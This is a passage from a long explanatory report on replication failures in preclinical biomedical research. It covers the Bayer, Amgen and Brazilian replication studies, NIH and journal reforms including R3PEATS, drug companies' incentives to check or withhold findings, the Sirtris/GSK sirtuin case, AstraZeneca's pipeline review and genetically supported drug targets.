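| Meaning of success | Robust enough to support a drug programme | Published data agreed with Bayer's | Passed at least three of five statistical criteria |

The success rate can depend heavily on the unit counted. By the same majority rule, 40% of the project's positive effects succeeded, but when the team combined the effects within each experiment or paper, only eight of 33 experiments (24%) and six of 19 papers (32%) did. The 24% is almost identical to Bayer's figure by coincidence, since Bayer counted whole projects and judged them differently.

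The definition of success matters even more. Only 13 of the 97 positive effects (13%) passed all five criteria, which is close to Amgen's rate, while 79% of all positive effects had the same direction in the replication. Amgen also tested whether findings held in additional models, which the project did not, so a paper could pass the project's criteria and still have been one of Amgen's failures.

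The 46% includes null effects, which passed more often. Without them, the figure was 40%. The companies were looking for treatments and targets that did something, so they had little reason to test null results. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that 54% of the original findings failed to meet the statistical criteria, which refers to the remaining 61 of the 112 effects. This does not mean that 54% of the papers were wrong, since a single paper could contribute both successes and failures, as the one on JQ1 did.

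Researchers would have to test both groups of papers by the same rules to find out whether those that interested Amgen were less reliable than those the project chose. Anyone can rescore the project's replications by a stricter standard because its data are public, but Amgen's data are not public.

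## What public funders and journals changed, 2012 to 2026

Bayer and Amgen could only choose which academic findings to use. Journals and public funders had more influence over how researchers produced those findings, because academic careers depend on publications and grants. After 2012 they asked for fuller reporting and later paid for some replications, but they seldom checked whether new findings had become more reliable.

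### Reporting checklists and grant rules

In 2014 the NIH and more than 30 journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, adopted common checklists for preclinical papers, according to a timeline from the Gulf Coast Consortia (2025), a group of research institutions in Texas. The checklists covered blinding, random assignment to groups and how sample sizes were calculated.

Begley had complained about several of the same problems, but a reporting rule does not correct them directly. An author can comply by stating that no one was blinded. Readers then know to be careful, and the author may blind the next experiment to avoid repeating the admission, but disclosure does not make the published result less biased.

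At least two studies tested whether checklists improved reporting. The *Nature* journals introduced a checklist in May 2013, and *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (NPQIP Collaborative Group, 2019) compared papers from before and after that date. Among animal studies, the share that fully reported randomisation, blinding, sample size calculations and exclusions rose from zero to about 16%. In similar papers from other publishers it stayed below 1%.

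The journal *PLOS ONE* took part in a randomised trial, a stronger design. Its staff asked randomly chosen authors to submit a completed checklist for animal research. Hair, Macleod, Sena and colleagues (2019) found that no paper in either group reported everything on the list. Editors may therefore need to enforce the checklist. Neither study repeated any experiments, so neither can show whether better reporting went with sounder findings.

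In 2014 Collins and Tabak, who then led the NIH, wrote that they shared the growing concern about reproducibility and described the measures they planned. Since 2016, NIH grant applicants have had to discuss weaknesses in the earlier research they build on, explain how they will keep their experiments unbiased, account for variables such as sex, and plan how to authenticate materials such as cell lines. NIH's *Enhancing Reproducibility through Rigor and Transparency* gives guidance on applications and progress reports.

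These rules apply before the experiment begins, so they could improve the work itself. But a promise in an application doesn't show that the laboratory kept it. According to NIH minutes (2026), Jennifer Manly, a member of the council that advises the NIH director, pointed out in January 2026 that a new NIH proposal did not explain which parts of the agency's 2014 guidance had succeeded. Four months later the agency wrote that its efforts on replication "have not yet led to widespread culture change".

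*Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research* (Cobey et al., 2024) reports a survey of about 1,600 researchers. Of these, 72% agreed that biomedicine had a reproducibility crisis, but only 16% said their institution had procedures to improve reproducibility. Most (83%) thought a replication would be harder to fund than a new study. Only about 7% of those invited took part, and people who worried about the problem may have been more likely to respond.

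### The Dutch replication grants

The Dutch Research Council had begun to address the shortage of money in 2016, when it became the first national funder to offer grants specifically for replication. It set aside €3 million for a three-year pilot. The psychologist Daniël Lakens had urged it to fund replication. Lakens (2016) recalled telling the council, about four years before the pilot, that the law required it both to stimulate new research and to improve the quality of research, and that it should focus more on quality.

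The pilot covered the social sciences, health research and healthcare innovation. Applicants had to choose "cornerstone" studies, meaning ones that researchers cited often or had influenced policy. Editage's *Dutch organization launches world’s first national fund for replication studies* reported that the council planned to fund about ten projects a year, which works out at roughly €100,000 each.

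Choosing influential studies makes sense when money is short, because an error in one of them can mislead many people. In *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), three council staff members look back on ten years of the grants. They accept that science would move very slowly if researchers published only when they were certain, but they object that researchers get little reward for going back to an influential finding once others have started to build on it.

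Derksen, Meirmans and colleagues (2024), who had run such replications, argue in *Replication studies in the Netherlands* that replicators often need to improve on the original study, even if that means departing from its protocol. Such changes make a replication a better test of the claim, but they also give the original authors a reason to reject a negative result.

The grants can settle questions about particular findings, but ten projects a year are too few to directly improve the reliability of Dutch research as a whole by much. Scientists may take more care with an important result if they expect somebody to check it. To detect that effect, the council would have to compare new Dutch findings with older ones, or with findings from a country without such grants.

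### The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative

Bayer, Amgen and the cancer project had all selected prominent or commercially interesting work. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative instead started from a broad search of its country's biomedical papers, published from 1998 to 2017. It looked for experiments that used one of three common methods:

- **The MTT assay.** Living cells turn a yellow dye purple, so the depth of colour indicates how many cells in a dish are alive and active.
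- **RT-PCR.** Researchers copy a gene's RNA into DNA and multiply it to measure how active the gene is.
- **The elevated plus maze.** A rat or mouse explores a raised cross with two walled arms and two open ones. Anxious animals tend to stay out of the open arms.

The organisers chose 20 experiments for each method and assigned each experiment to three laboratories, for a planned total of 180 replications. They took only statistically significant results mentioned in the original paper's title or abstract, and left out experiments that needed materials nobody sold or would cost more than about $1,300 to repeat. These limits kept costs down. The organisers told eLife's *Reproducibility* that the whole budget was about $208,000, or some $1,450 per completed replication. The cancer project had spent $52,574 per paper.

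The laboratories did not know the original result or who had obtained it. Each received a protocol based on the published article and used its best judgement to fill gaps where the article left out details. The organisers asked the original authors for missing information but did not use their answers in the protocols. They wanted to know how often a competent laboratory could get the same result from the published paper alone, whereas the cancer project had tried to recreate the original conditions as closely as possible.

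Fifty-six laboratories carried out 143 replications of 56 experiments. A committee that could not see the results then judged whether each replication was valid, and excluded 53. The most common reasons were departures from the protocol, counting the wrong thing as an independent sample, and too few samples. The main analysis used the remaining 90 replications of 45 experiments.

| Criterion | Experiments that passed |
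|---|---|
| Original result inside the replications' 95% prediction interval | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| At least half of the laboratories judged the replication a success | 19 of 45 (42%) |
| Combined replications inside the original 95% confidence interval | 13 of 45 (29%) |
| At least half of the replications significant in the original direction | 10 of 45 (22%) |
| Combined replications significant in the original direction | 9 of 45 (20%) |
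| At least half of the criteria that applied | 12 of 45 (27%) |

Effects also shrank. In the median original experiment, the group with the higher average exceeded the other by 80%, compared with 8% in the median replication. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the organisers had selected significant results to replicate.

The organisers planned for a 95% chance of detecting the original effect, but the replications had less statistical power than intended because their measurements varied much more than the published ones. Relative to the average, the spread in the original experiments was typically about half that in the replications, and for RT-PCR it was barely more than a quarter. Selection explains part of this gap, since an experiment with unusually little spread reaches significance more easily. Low power makes significance harder to reach but the prediction interval test easier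 to pass. Limiting the analysis to the 35 experiments with at least 80% power raised the share with significant combined results from 20% to 26% and lowered the share that passed the prediction interval test from 44% to 38%, which left the general result unchanged.

Excluding more than a third of the replications gave the organisers a lot of discretion, even though the committee could not see the results. However, putting the rejected replications back barely changed the success rates. The organisers also recalculated the rate under many combinations of criteria, exclusions and statistical methods. The resulting rates ranged from 0% to 78%, with a median of 25%, and half lay between 19% and 33%.

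The replicating laboratories departed from their registered protocols in 95% of the replications, though often in small ways. But poor work in these laboratories alone would not obviously explain why the published results differed from the replications more than the replications differed from each other. The laboratories still disagreed a good deal among themselves, although none had a reason to want a particular answer. The organisers told eLife that they had expected selective publication and flexible analysis to be the main problems, as in psychology, but came to think that the technical difficulty of the work also mattered.

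After posting their first results, the organisers reviewed the experiments with the laboratories and found errors in how they had compiled the data. They corrected 26 replications and changed seven decisions about validity. The range of success rates moved from 15–45% to 20–44%, so the conclusion did not change.

Before the experiments began, 70 researchers read summaries of the original studies and estimated the chance that each would replicate. Their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the strength of the replication evidence, which still leaves many wrong guesses. At Bayer, neither a journal's prestige nor the number of papers on a target predicted success. Experienced scientists may notice problems that these simple measures don't capture, and a funder could ask for their predictions when it decides which findings to check. The other predictors the organisers tested were mostly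 weak, and there were so many that some would have appeared to work by chance.

Novelty can't be the whole explanation for failed replications, though Gorski argues that landmark papers fail because they are surprising. Many of the Brazilian papers reported fairly routine results with standard methods, and most of those did not replicate well either.

### What a test of the reforms would need

Neither the Brazilian results nor the cancer project's can show whether the reforms succeeded or failed. The cancer papers appeared from 2010 to 2012, before the NIH and the journals agreed on their checklists. The Brazilian papers date from 1998 to 2017, so most of them also came too early, and most Brazilian laboratories did not depend on NIH grants.

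A proper test would apply the same replication procedure to papers from before and after a reform. If the reform raised the share of experiments that replicate from 27%, the Brazilian majority rate, to 45%, researchers would need to complete replications of about 110 experiments from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

The evidence from clinical trials is closer to a before-and-after comparison. Registration requires researchers to record publicly, before they know the results, which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. Without it, they can measure several outcomes and emphasise the best result. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the NIH's heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before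 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published after registration became standard, two (8%) did.

A drop this large is unlikely to be chance, but registration may not have caused all of it. Medicine had changed in many other ways before the later trials. Doctors already had effective drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol, for instance, so a new treatment had less room to improve on ordinary care. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a shift between trials against a placebo and trials against another treatment, because the balance between them had not changed.

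A simple calculation also suggests that choosing among outcomes can't explain everything. If a useless drug is tested on ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a significant benefit is about 22%. Outcomes in heart trials are correlated, which lowers the chance. Reaching 57% would require either other kinds of flexibility or a fair number of drugs that worked.

Even if registration caused most of the drop in heart trials, it might do less for laboratory work. A large trial follows a detailed protocol that many people have agreed on before the first patient enrols. The Brazilian laboratories had trouble fixing their methods in advance because they had not yet worked with the animal or cell line in question, and they often departed from their plans. The organisers told eLife they would now let each laboratory run a pilot before registering a final protocol. They also thought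 most laboratories could keep exploring freely, provided some teams had the skills and discipline to confirm important findings.

### The NIH's replication programme

The NIH considered building such teams in 2026. Congress had already provided $10 million for replication experiments and a search for signs of academic fraud, according to the Good Science Project. The agency also had a small replication initiative and a replication prize. In January its director, Jay Bhattacharya, told the Council of Councils, an NIH advisory body that includes Manly, that scientists see replication as less prestigious than original research. He suggested supporting researchers who mainly do replications, starting a journal for their results, and judging scientists partly by how openly they share data.

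NIH's first proposal, *R3PEATS*, requested $175 million over five years, including $100 million for five national replication centres that would repeat high-impact studies and look for the conditions that made results vary. The rest would pay mainly for training and for experiments with incentives, such as new criteria for promotion.

Council members raised several objections. Manly thought the plan paid too much attention to repeating studies and too little to improving original ones, and had earlier asked for assurance that nobody would use replication to discredit whole fields. Karen Johnston argued that scientists already knew how to be rigorous, but that the cost and the lack of academic credit kept them from repeating studies. Russell Van Gelder warned that replications which did nothing to advance a field would hold it back, and preferred studies that combined a replication with a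 new step.

Johnston's point fits the survey by Cobey and colleagues, in which most researchers expected trouble getting money for a replication. But it supports paying for replications as well as changing incentives. Van Gelder's warning is harder to reconcile with the history of the ALS drugs. Although failed replications of the lithium result in mice advanced no new treatment, patients and doctors needed to know about them.

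The NIH revised the plan twice. In the May version, NIH's *R3PEATS* (2026), the agency kept four replication centres, added small awards for laboratories that wanted to repeat and extend a study, and promised to define success before each experiment. The council was still uneasy, and FABBS's *NIH Council of Councils Holds Spring Meeting* (2026) reports that members feared a few institutions would dominate replication research and the NIH would become the judge of which findings were strong or weak. The NIH sent a third version to the council in September and announced the programme that month.

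| Version | Total | Replication centres | Other large items |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $175 million | $100 million | Testing metrics and incentives, $40 million; education, $27.5 million |
| May | $161.7 million | $74.4 million | Testing metrics and incentives, $40.3 million; education and awards, $24.4 million |
| September | $174 million | None | "Multi-team triangulation", $45 million; "network and community", $44.75 million; "grassroots rigor projects", $42.4 million; awards for scholars, $38.25 million |

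Aaron Brown wrote in Reason magazine in October 2026 that the programme would "not check anything". None of its five budget lines was for replicating published findings. Brown blamed the council, many of whose members work at institutions that receive NIH grants, and compared the process to asking people whether they would like an audit. He calculated that the money could have paid for a few thousand replications at about $50,000 per paper.

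The NIH's case rests partly on what it means by replication. It calls a finding "replicable" if the same methods give the same result, and "reproducible" if independent researchers reach the same conclusion by different methods. (Errington and colleagues use "reproducible" in a narrower sense.) By May the agency had said that both kinds of test belonged in the programme. The name "multi-team triangulation" suggests the second kind, in which several groups test one hypothesis by different methods and can expose a flaw that an exact repeat would copy.

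The NIH also argues that it has to change what scientists get credit for. In its strategy statement, it promises to reward rigorous researchers, involve scientists in choosing areas ready for replication, and keep supporting independent replication research. Michael Chiang, who presented the proposals, told the council that it is hard to find out why a replication has failed. Counting failures would not be enough to explain them, and the cancer project mostly had to leave its own failures unexplained.

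Brown is right that the September budget sets nothing aside for repeating published experiments, and the NIH has not justified setting the amount at zero. When different methods disagree, researchers can't tell whether the original result was wrong or the new method tested something else unless someone also repeats the original experiment. Bhattacharya had told the council in January that independent replication was the most important protection against research designed to confirm what its authors already believed. But Brown overstates the problem in claiming that nothing will be checked, because teams could include direct replications in their triangulation or grassroots projects.

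Brown's figure of a few thousand replications is also optimistic, since the cancer project finished only about a quarter of the experiments it had selected. The NIH could finish a larger share, because it can make sharing data and materials a condition of its grants, which the cancer project had no power to do. It could also afford to test whether its earlier reforms worked. At the cancer project's average cost, comparing 110 papers from before the reforms with 110 from after them would cost about $12 million, or 7% of the R3PEATS budget, if each paper yielded one completed experiment. FASEB's *Washington Update* describes plans for an NIH Office of Replication and Reproducibility that would develop measures of replication success, so the agency may yet make such a comparison.

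Another part of the initiative aims to help readers of a paper find existing replications that they would otherwise miss. In January Bhattacharya had imagined a PubMed button that would summarise the replications of any paper. Linked Discoveries, the tool that the NIH (2026) launched on 24 September, does less. It uses AI to map the publications most closely related to a paper, including replication studies and retractions, and covers more than 29 million publications. It leaves readers to judge whether a finding has held up, so the NIH doesn't become the arbiter that council members feared. A scientist who looks up a paper that the cancer project tried to replicate may now come across the replication, but the tool can't show a failed replication that a drug company never published.

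## What the companies' stake corrected and what it left alone

Drug companies had a more direct financial interest in reliable findings than funders or journals did. For that interest to improve research as a whole, four things have to happen:

- The next step costs enough to give the company a reason to check the finding.
- The company does the check well.
- The company discloses the result if the finding fails.
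- Other researchers correct the finding or stop relying on it.

Bayer and Amgen checked findings because drug programmes are costly, and they seem to have done so with reasonable care, although outsiders can't confirm this. They disclosed only summaries, in Amgen's case up to a decade after the checks, so other researchers could not correct the individual findings.

### Why a company checks and then keeps quiet

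A rough calculation with assumed figures shows why a company might behave this way. Suppose a check takes four person-years of work, the most that Bayer's validation projects took, at €200,000 each, for a total of €0.8 million. Suppose also that the next stage of the programme costs €10 million and that one finding in four holds up, as at Bayer.

A company that skips the check spends €10 million on every project. A company that checks first spends €0.8 million on every project and another €10 million on the quarter whose findings hold up, an average of €3.3 million. Checking saves €6.7 million per project. It would still save €4.2 million if half of all findings held up, and would lose money only if more than 92% did.

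This assumes that the check is never wrong. Suppose it rejects one in five sound findings and passes one in 20 unsound ones. The company now saves slightly more on the next stage, €6.8 million per project, because it stops more projects. But in one project out of 20 it drops a sound target. Checking is still worthwhile unless a sound target is worth more than about €137 million to the company at this early point. For a target that might lead to a very profitable drug, the company would have good reason to repeat a failed check before dropping the target.

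A company that learns a finding has failed saves its money whether or not it publishes the result. Writing up the result takes staff time and earns the company nothing. A rival that was about to run the same check saves €0.8 million by reading about it, and a rival that was about to skip the check saves €10 million. If five companies each check the same finding in private, they spend €4 million in total, when one published check would have cost €0.8 million. All five would gain if everyone published, but each does best if the others publish and it doesn't. Publishing can also show competitors which targets interest a company, and Amgen had signed confidentiality agreements with some of the original authors.

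Companies have even less reason to announce that a finding held up, since that would tell rivals which target to pursue. The literature therefore lacks both the successful checks and the failed ones.

Kannt and Wieland (2016) wrote in *Managing risks in drug discovery* that repeating the key studies was mandatory before starting a long drug programme. Aimo Kannt worked in diabetes research at the French company Sanofi. He and Wieland wanted companies to design experiments that could prove an idea wrong, and to treat a well-founded decision to stop a project as a success. They also suggested that funders pay academic grants in two instalments. The first would cover a replication of the earlier work, and the second would depend on the result. This would give university laboratories some of the incentive to check that companies already have, and academics have less reason than companies to hide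 the result.

### Amgen's attempt to publish its failures

In February 2016 Amgen tried to make disclosure easier. F1000Research's *Industry and academic leaders collaborate to launch new publishing platform* (2016) announced a channel called Preclinical Reproducibility and Robustness, where anyone could publish a replication whether or not it confirmed the original. Sasha Kamb, Amgen's head of research, and Bruce Alberts, a former editor-in-chief of *Science*, championed the channel. Companies had generally kept their replications private until then, according to Times Higher Education's *Amgen launches new platform to help fix scientific ‘reproducibility crisis’* (2016).

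Alberts and Kamb (2016) argued in *Publishing confirming and non-confirming data* that unreliable findings force both companies and academics to spend heavily on validating results instead of extending them. They wanted companies to publish both their failed and their successful replications. All five companies in the example would gain under this arrangement.

The channel removed some of the obstacles. According to Alzforum's *Truth Will Out*, F1000Research posts an article within days, once an editor has checked that it meets basic standards, and named referees then review it publicly. Authors must provide their full methods and data, and the original researchers can reply on the same site.

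Amgen contributed three failed replications at the launch. They concerned a cancer drug that had seemed promising against Alzheimer's disease, a gene linked to insulin sensitivity in mice, and a protein whose inhibition was supposed to help cells clear away harmful proteins. None was a cancer study, so they provided no information about the 47 unconfirmed papers of 2012. According to *Nature*'s report on the launch, excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, Amgen had failed to reproduce many other studies but found publishing the failures too slow and costly.

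F1000Research said in a later appeal for submissions, *Call for papers*, that the three articles had started some of the open discussion it wanted. The channel, now called a gateway, still invites replications. Its page, *Preclinical Reproducibility and Robustness*, lists Alberts and Kamb as advisers and Begley as a board member. The gateway has also published other kinds of article, such as *Reproducibility2020* (2017), a report on progress and priorities in the field.

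Quick publication makes disclosure easier but doesn't reward a company for it. Alberts told Alzforum that scientists who correct the record get no credit for it, so academics have a similar problem. The channel let willing companies publish, and Amgen showed that a company could do so without obvious harm, but neither gave unwilling companies a reason to follow.

### Sirtris: a $720 million purchase and a late check

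Companies do not always check a result in time, even when the next step is expensive. In 2008 the British drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) bought Sirtris, a Massachusetts biotech company, for about $720 million, or $22.50 a share according to BioWorld. Sirtris was developing drugs to activate sirtuins, a family of seven enzymes that many scientists believed had a role in ageing. Patricia Dimond reported in the trade press that GSK said the purchase reflected its strategy of pursuing the best new science.

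The idea came from work by David Sinclair, a Harvard biologist and co-founder of Sirtris. Scientific American's *Thinning the Fog around Sirtuins* describes the dispute that followed. In 2003 Sinclair's team reported that resveratrol, a substance found in red wine, sped up sirtuins in a test tube and lengthened the lives of yeast cells by up to 60%. Sirtuins are enzymes that remove small chemical groups from other proteins. The team measured their speed using a protein fragment with a fluorescent tag that glowed once the enzyme had removed the group.

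In 2005 other researchers reported that resveratrol had no such effect on fragments without the tag. Living cells do not contain the tag, so the result Sirtris was building on might have been an artifact of the test. This objection was published three years before GSK bought the company.

Amgen's scientists reached the same conclusion after the purchase. *Resveratrol is Not a Direct Activator of SIRT1 Enzyme Activity* (Beher, Wu and colleagues, 2009) questioned whether resveratrol acted on SIRT1, the sirtuin that Sirtris was targeting. In 2010 Pfizer's scientists extended the criticism to Sirtris's own, more potent compounds, which also worked only with the tag and affected many other proteins. One of them, SRT1720, did not lower blood sugar in mice on a high-fat diet, although Sirtris had reported benefits in rodents.

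Repeating the original test would not have helped GSK, because resveratrol does speed up the reaction when the tag is present. GSK needed an experiment without the tag, which would have cost less than 0.3% of the purchase price even at $2 million, the top of Freedman and colleagues' estimated range for a replication. GSK may have known about the objection and judged the possible reward worth the risk, which would not have been absurd for a company hoping to treat several diseases of ageing with one class of drug.

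Amgen and Pfizer published these results even though Amgen, at least, was keeping many other failures unpublished. They may have done so because the results cast doubt on a competitor's expensive purchase, so publishing them didn't help rivals. The scientists may also have wanted to settle a famous argument.

According to Biopharmconsortium's *Update on anti-aging biology, sirtuins, and Sirtris/GlaxoSmithKline* (2010), Sirtris and GSK disputed the criticism, suggesting that the compounds Pfizer made for its experiments contained impurities and that the drugs increased SIRT1 activity in cells even if they needed the tag in a test tube. Exchanging samples could have tested the objection about impurities.

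GSK stopped developing SRT501, a formulation of resveratrol and the lead drug from the deal. WRAL TechWire's *GSK to close Sirtris unit, move research to Philadelphia* (2013) reports that the drug had not worked well enough in cancer patients and had worsened kidney damage. But the company kept investing in other compounds. In 2011 Sinclair said GSK was spending $100 million a year on sirtuins, according to Xconomy's *Big Pharma Attempts to Extend Own Lifespan by Activating Sirtuins* (2011).

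The critics were only partly right. *Evidence for a Common Mechanism of SIRT1 Regulation by Allosteric Activators* (Hubbard, Gomes and colleagues, March 2013) reported that the tag mimicked bulky, water-repelling amino acids that occur naturally in some of the proteins SIRT1 acts on. Sirtris's compounds sped up the enzyme on untagged fragments of two such proteins. The team then found more than 400 other candidate proteins with a suitable sequence. It tested five, and three of them worked.

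In a more convincing experiment, the team changed a single amino acid in SIRT1. The altered enzyme still worked normally but responded more weakly to all 117 activating compounds tested. The compounds increased the amount of mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, in mouse cells with normal SIRT1 but not in cells with an equivalent change. If the compounds had been working through some unrelated protein, altering SIRT1 should have made no difference.

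Fourteen of the 30 authors worked for Sirtris, and Sinclair was a paid consultant to the company. Their interest in the result is a reason for caution, but a separate group at the University of Bayreuth in Germany published evidence for the same explanation. Together the studies make a reasonable case that the compounds can directly increase SIRT1's activity on some proteins, but they do not show that this helps patients.

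Five days after the *Science* paper appeared, news broke that GSK was closing the Sirtris site, where about 60 employees remained. Xconomy's *GlaxoSmithKline Shuts Down Sirtris, Five Years After $720M Buyout* (2013) quotes a GSK spokeswoman calling the research "highly successful" and saying it now needed the resources of the wider company. She also said that GSK had not started any new clinical programmes because Sirtris first had to develop tools to show that its compounds acted on SIRT1. So five years after the purchase, GSK was still paying for a kind of target validation that companies normally do at the start.

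GSK hoped to have new drugs in trials within three or four years. According to the review *Sirtuins*, no sirtuin activator had won approval by 2022. *Human Sirtuin Regulators* reports that researchers interrupted the only trial of one later compound, SRT3025, after it had a potentially fatal effect on heart rhythm, and that development of another, SRT2379, also ended. *SIRT1 in Neurodegenerative Diseases*, a review from September 2026, still says it is controversial whether resveratrol is a direct activator.

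### Judging one's own product

Buying Sirtris gave GSK a stake in a positive result. A negative result saved Amgen money when it was checking an academic's paper, but a negative result for a drug that a company already owns can destroy the value of its investment. Individual employees face the same pressure. Jack Scannell, a former drug industry analyst who now runs a biotech company, says in Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that scientists very rarely call their own laboratory models rubbish, because they worry that their programmes will be cut.

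Evidence from drug trials suggests that this interest affects what companies publish. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what appeared in journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, whereas the FDA had judged 51% of all 74 positive.

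*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, covered drug and medical device studies more broadly. Industry-sponsored studies were about 27% more likely than others to report favourable efficacy results, and the usual measures of study quality did not explain the gap. Sponsors may compare their product with a weak treatment or leave out disappointing results, but they may also pay only for trials they expect to succeed, so bias may not account for the whole gap.

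Since 1962, US law has required companies to show the FDA that a new drug is effective as well as safe before they can sell it, and a journal article alone is not enough. The FDA sees a trial's plan as well as its results, so a company can't easily switch to a more flattering outcome afterwards. Turner and colleagues could measure the distortion in the published literature only because the FDA had kept its own assessments of trials that the companies had left unpublished.

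Like Amgen's replication team with academic findings, the regulator checks somebody else's claims about a finished drug and loses nothing if they are false. But its assessments did not correct what the journals had published, and most doctors presumably never read the assessments. Disclosure needed separate rules, such as trial registration.

The FDA also judges the drug, not the science that led to it. Scannell points out that regulators approve some drugs that nobody can explain and others whose accepted explanation later proves wrong. For example, researchers first thought that one class of cancer drugs starved tumours of blood vessels, but later suggested that the drugs make those vessels more normal, which lets chemotherapy get in. Approval is good evidence that patients benefit but much weaker evidence that the original laboratory finding was right.

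### AstraZeneca's review of its own failures

Companies sometimes examine their own record closely, especially when it is bad. AstraZeneca, another large British drug company, was less productive than the industry average from 2005 to 2010. Its scientists reviewed every small-molecule drug project from those years and published their conclusions in *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014). They identified five things a project needs to get right: the target, the tissue, the safety, the patients and the commercial potential. AstraZeneca made this "5R framework" the basis for deciding which projects to continue.

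According to Kannt and Wieland's summary of the review, drugs that failed in Phase II most often failed because they did not work, and the main reason they did not work was a weak link between the target and the disease. Projects with human genetic evidence for that link succeeded in Phase II nearly twice as often as others. Projects that had a biomarker of efficacy when Phase II began succeeded more than three times as often as those without one. A biomarker of efficacy is a measurement, such as a blood test, that shows early whether a drug is having the intended effect.

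AstraZeneca also encouraged "truth seeking", which meant that scientists should ask harder questions about a project instead of concentrating on moving it to the next stage. If managers reward teams for the number of drug candidates they produce, teams have a reason to produce weak ones.

AstraZeneca later reported that the share of its drug candidates that got from nomination to the end of Phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The three phases of trials take more than eight years on average, so the later figure can't follow one group of drugs from start to finish and presumably combines the success rates of different drugs at different stages. AstraZeneca also began from an unusually bad period, after which some recovery was likely whatever it did. And a company can raise its success rate by choosing less risky projects,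 without producing more or better medicines. The people who reported the improvement were also AstraZeneca employees who owned its shares.

The framework did not remove the main problem, lack of efficacy. Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Target discovery at AstraZeneca* says that this remained a root cause of failure and led AstraZeneca to put more effort into finding targets.

AstraZeneca had more to gain from publishing this review than Amgen had from naming 47 papers. AstraZeneca could present the failures as belonging to an earlier period and show investors and recruits that it had learned from them. The review gave other companies useful general lessons, but academic researchers could not use those lessons to identify which published findings were wrong.

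### Targets with human genetic support

Researchers can depend less on unreliable mouse experiments by starting with evidence from people. Some people are born with a gene that works unusually well or badly, and their health can show what a drug acting on that gene's protein might do over a lifetime. Kannt and Wieland's example is PCSK9, a protein that affects cholesterol. In 2003 researchers found that mutations that make it overactive cause very high cholesterol. Others later found that people with a disabled copy of the gene have very low levels of harmful cholesterol and are protected against heart disease. Several companies made antibodies that block the protein, and regulators approved the first of these drugs in 2015.

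In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) tested whether drug programmes backed by human genetic evidence were more likely to succeed. They collected 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease from programmes begun since 2000, and looked for human genetic studies linking the same gene to the same or a very similar disease. Of these pairings, 7.3% had such support. Programmes with support were 2.6 times as likely as others to get from Phase I to the market, and the advantage was greatest in Phases II and III. When the evidence came from diseases caused by a single gene, programmes were 3.7 times as likely to reach the market.

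Other groups have found similar results. In *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, King, Davis and Degner (2019) of the drug company AbbVie retested an earlier estimate and confirmed that genetic support was associated with more success in Phases II and III. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* reports that trials that stopped early were less likely to have genetic support (odds ratio 0.73). AbbVie's study is also an example of a company publishing a successful replication. AbbVie risked little by publishing it, because a general result about genetics does not reveal to rivals which target AbbVie thinks is promising.

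Most of this evidence is retrospective. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out that researchers usually discovered the genetic link after the drug programme had begun, so it is less clear how much a company would gain by choosing targets this way from the start. King and colleagues did find that the advantage held for later successes when the evidence came from single-gene diseases. A genetic link also does not by itself make a gene a good target. Large genetic surveys had linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes before 2020, but among those without additional evidence from a single-gene disease, only one was the target of a marketed diabetes drug.

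In 2016 Kannt and Wieland described a shift in the industry towards targets with strong human evidence. Figures from Minikel and colleagues suggest the shift has been small so far. Of the active programmes in clinical trials, 4.8% had genetic support, compared with 4.2% of those no longer in development, a difference that chance could explain. They also found that even for targets already tested in people and with genetic support for at least one disease, companies had pursued 17 uses without genetic support for every use with it.

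Part of the reason is delay, since most of the known genetic links are recent, and when genetic evidence did prompt a drug programme, the first trial came 13 years later on average. Many of the proteins involved are also hard to reach with a drug. But companies had known about the advantage since at least 2015, when the first large study appeared, and even with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake per drug, they had not yet changed their overall choice of targets very much.

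### Why a finding can replicate and still not help patients

Genetic evidence helps because it comes from the species that will take the drug. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) distinguish a laboratory model's reliability, which is how consistently it gives the same answer when researchers repeat the test, from its predictive validity. They define predictive validity as how closely the model's ranking of possible drugs would match the ranking from a more decisive test, such as a trial in patients, if samples were large enough to remove chance. Larger groups of animals improve only reliability, because if mice respond to a drug differently from people, testing more mice doesn't remove the difference. In the ALS retests, for instance, riluzole failed in careful mouse experiments although it modestly helps patients.

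Scannell and Bosley measured predictive validity as a correlation, where 0 means the model's ranking is useless and 1 means it is perfect. They then calculated how often a team would choose drugs that work if it tested many candidates and kept the best scorers. The table applies their method to a case where one candidate in 100 would work in patients. Each cell gives the share of the chosen candidates that would work.

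| | Team keeps the best 1 in 100 | Team keeps the best 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.4 | 9% | 21% |
| Same model, ten times as many candidates tested per choice | 14% | 28% |
| Same number of candidates, correlation of 0.5 | 13% | 35% |

For a team that already tests 10,000 candidates for each one it keeps, a slightly better model is worth more than a tenfold increase in testing. This is Scannell and Bosley's main result, and it held across much of the range they examined. The first column shows a case where it does not hold, but the second is closer to the position of modern drug companies, which screen very large libraries.

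Most scientists would regard a change of 0.1 in a correlation as too small to notice. They usually can't measure it either, because they would have to give patients many drugs, including many that had looked bad in the laboratory. Managers can easily count how many compounds a laboratory tests per month, so they may raise that number even if the model gets worse.

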